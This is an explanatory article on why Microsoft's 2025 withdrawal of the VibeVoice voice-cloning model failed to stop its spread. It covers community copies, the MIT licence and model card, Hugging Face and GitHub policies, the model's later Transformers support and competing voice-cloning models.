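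Some developers had unintentionally preserved the code by building it into their own programs. One example is Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-Large*, a demonstration that users could run in a web browser. Around the time of Microsoft's release, a user had uploaded a folder of model code for it, apparently including the main inference file. Another user had duplicated the whole demonstration. In October 2025 the duplicate no longer started, but its files were still there.

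Sarracino's add-on for ComfyUI also contained the code. When someone on Hacker News asked in mid-September whether any links still worked, one user linked to the add-on and another to the community copy.

By May 2026, there was also a C++ program that could run VibeVoice-1.5B with voice cloning and without Microsoft's software environment. The user cstr announced it in *GGUF + pure-C++ runtime in CrispASR*, a post in the discussion section of Microsoft's own Hugging Face page for the model.

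### Why the removal did not reach them

Deleting a file from a website stops new downloads from that address but doesn't affect saved copies, and anyone with a saved copy can publish it elsewhere. Microsoft could have switched off a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but VibeVoice runs on users' computers without needing to contact the company.

Saving a copy was also easy. The weights of VibeVoice-Large take up 17.6 gigabytes, which takes about 23 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Microsoft had offered them for nine days.

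Only one person with the files had to repost them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people had saved the weights and each had a chance of just 1 in 200 of publishing them. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The real numbers are unknown, and people don't decide independently. But the removal could have worked only if nearly everyone who had the weights kept them private.

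The Hacker News users argued about the difference between cloning a repository, which saves it on the user's own computer, and forking it, which creates a copy under the user's GitHub account. Microsoft owns GitHub, so one of them warned that forks might not survive "if they go on a deleting spree". Microsoft evidently did not carry out a mass deletion, since the community copy was still on GitHub in May 2026.

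### The licence and the model card

Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which gives anyone permission to "deal in the Software without restriction", including using, copying, changing, publishing and selling it. The main condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence lists no forbidden uses, has no expiry date and has no clause on whether the owner can withdraw the permission.

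The people who host copies rely on this. LeeAeron argues that the licence grants the right to redistribute the model, and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a DMCA complaint, a request under United States copyright law that a website take down an unauthorised copy. AEmotion Studio also says the licence "remains in force" on the weights Microsoft withdrew.

Microsoft could reply that it never permitted impersonation without consent or several other uses, because its model card states that the release is "not intended or licensed" for them. LeeAeron's page includes the same sentence a little below the uploader's argument, and it is the best objection to that argument.

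The card is a weak basis for the objection, though. It also excludes any use "prohibited by MIT License", but the MIT licence doesn't prohibit any use. Whoever wrote the card may not have thought carefully about how it relates to the licence.

Even if a court treated the card as part of the licence, the copies would probably remain lawful, because the card restricts how people use the model and posting a copy does not involve imitating anyone. A user who cloned an actor's voice for a parody would be in a weaker position, because the parody might fall outside Microsoft's licence even if it were otherwise legal. The card's status hardly matters for fraud, which is a crime whatever the licence allows.

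Some of the law is unsettled. The MIT licence covers "software and associated documentation", which may not include weights. Copyright may not protect weights at all, because a training process sets the numbers, not a human author. If it doesn't, the uploaders never needed a copyright licence, and Microsoft could not use copyright to enforce the limits in its model card. A court might also have to decide whether Microsoft could revoke a free licence from people who had already accepted it.

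### The platforms

Hugging Face could have removed the copies even if the licence allowed them. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which covers the rules as of August 2026, the company can remove content and suspend accounts for violations. 404 Media's July 2025 article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes the policy's ban on "fraudulent, or intentionally deceptive Content". Hugging Face also wrote in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it wanted to address consent in "how people's identities and expressions are represented".

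A fake recording of a real person could easily break these rules. It is less clear that a general voice model does, because it can imitate almost anyone but isn't built around a particular person.

Hugging Face has removed models that imitate a specific person. During Joe Biden's presidency, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down several models that produced songs in Xi's voice. A co-founder who removed one of them cited the company's rule against impersonation without consent, but 404 Media found similar models of Biden still online. The 2025 article describes models of real people that users had reposted on Hugging Face from the site Civitai. If the company left thousands of those up, it was unlikely to act against a general model like VibeVoice on its own initiative.

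There is no public sign that Microsoft or Hugging Face tried to have a copy of VibeVoice removed, and none of the uploaders mentioned here reports a takedown request. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository with the site's button opens a public discussion, so a complaint made that way would have been visible, but a legal letter or an email would not. Other copies may also have disappeared without anyone noting it.

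Microsoft owns GitHub, so it would not have had to persuade another company to remove copies there. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* explains that staff judge a project in context, including how its developers configure and market it and what they write in the README. The community copy's README presents VibeVoice as a tool for podcasts, which counts in its favour. However, the early version of the README included Microsoft's warning about deepfakes and fraud, and the May 2026 version does not.

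Microsoft left the community copy up on a site it owned, and itself still offered the weights of VibeVoice-1.5B. It seems to have wanted to stop distributing the code and the larger model, without trying to remove them from the internet. It may also have concluded that removing them was impossible.

### What changed for users

Users lost the official code, Microsoft's online demonstration and help from the team. Someone with little technical knowledge had to find a community copy, get the weights elsewhere and make the two work together. This probably put some people off, including some who wanted to make a fake clip for fun. It was a much smaller obstacle for a determined fraudster, because directions were available on a public forum within two weeks.

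On 6 September 2025, the maintainers of the community copy announced code for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new recordings. By May 2026 they described it as a way to adapt VibeVoice "to a new language or a new voice", but warned that it was experimental. VibeVoice could already imitate a voice without further training, so fine-tuning mattered more for new languages than for new voices.

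Fine-tuning would probably have become available even without the removal, because Microsoft had planned to publish example training code itself.

The larger model also became easier to run. AEmotion Studio's program MAESTRO can compress VibeVoice-Large as it loads, so that it needs only about 8 gigabytes of memory. It can then run on graphics cards with 12 or 16 gigabytes, which many gaming computers have.

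The removal also had a safety drawback. Microsoft had promised in the model card to update its repository with "appropriate mitigations" if it learned of problems, but people who use community copies don't automatically get such updates. They also have to trust that the uploader hasn't changed anything, because Microsoft no longer provides an official version of VibeVoice-Large for comparison.

### The Transformers version

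The most important change came a year later, when Hugging Face's Transformers library gained support for the larger model. In late August 2026, users still had to install an unfinished version of the library to use *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, Eric Bezzam's converted copy of VibeVoice-Large. The instructions already covered voice cloning and further training on recordings of a single speaker.

Hugging Face, which maintains Transformers, released the finished version on 10 September 2026. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the library's release notes, lists VibeVoice among the new models in version 5.17.0. Users no longer needed inference code from the community copy or a development version of the library. Bezzam fixed a bug in VibeVoice for the following version, released on 30 September.

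The release notes credit the VibeVoice code to the account "pengzhiliang". The name matches Zhiliang Peng, the first author of the VibeVoice paper, so a Microsoft researcher seems to have contributed to the model's return. Peng may have submitted the code around the time of the original release and left others to finish it, since the early README of the community copy already linked to a proposal to add VibeVoice to Transformers.

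Four days before the release, Microsoft's documentation page, *VibeVoice-TTS*, still listed installation as disabled, so the credit is not good evidence that Microsoft had changed its mind.

It is too early to tell how many people use the Transformers version. In June 2026, Bezzam's Hugging Face profile showed only 309 downloads for his earlier draft of the larger model and 177 for the smaller one, but those drafts came before the official release, when few people had a reason to look for them.

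### Other models that clone voices

Even if Microsoft had deleted every copy, people who wanted to imitate a voice could still have used other open-weight models. Microsoft's 2025 listening test included two of them, Higgs Audio V2 and Sesame CSM. Sesame CSM imitated voices about as closely as VibeVoice-Large. Listeners liked its speech much less overall, but that would matter less in a short voice message than in a long dialogue.

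The choice of speech models has grown since then. In October 2026 Hugging Face added Pocket TTS, from the French laboratory Kyutai, to Transformers. According to Releasebot, it can clone a voice from a recording and generates speech faster than real time on an ordinary CPU. It has 100 million parameters, far fewer than either long-form VibeVoice model.

Gradium Phonon TTS, a new model in the same Transformers release, is not a substitute. Its developer trained it with the same recipe as Pocket TTS but did not publish the component that turns a recording into voice data, so users have to choose from ready-made voices.

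VibeVoice-Large was harder to replace for long conversations between several speakers, such as a fake podcast or interview. A complete withdrawal in September 2025 might have made such recordings more difficult to produce for some months. By 2026 MOSS-TTSD, another open-weight model, could also generate them and imitated English voices about as closely.
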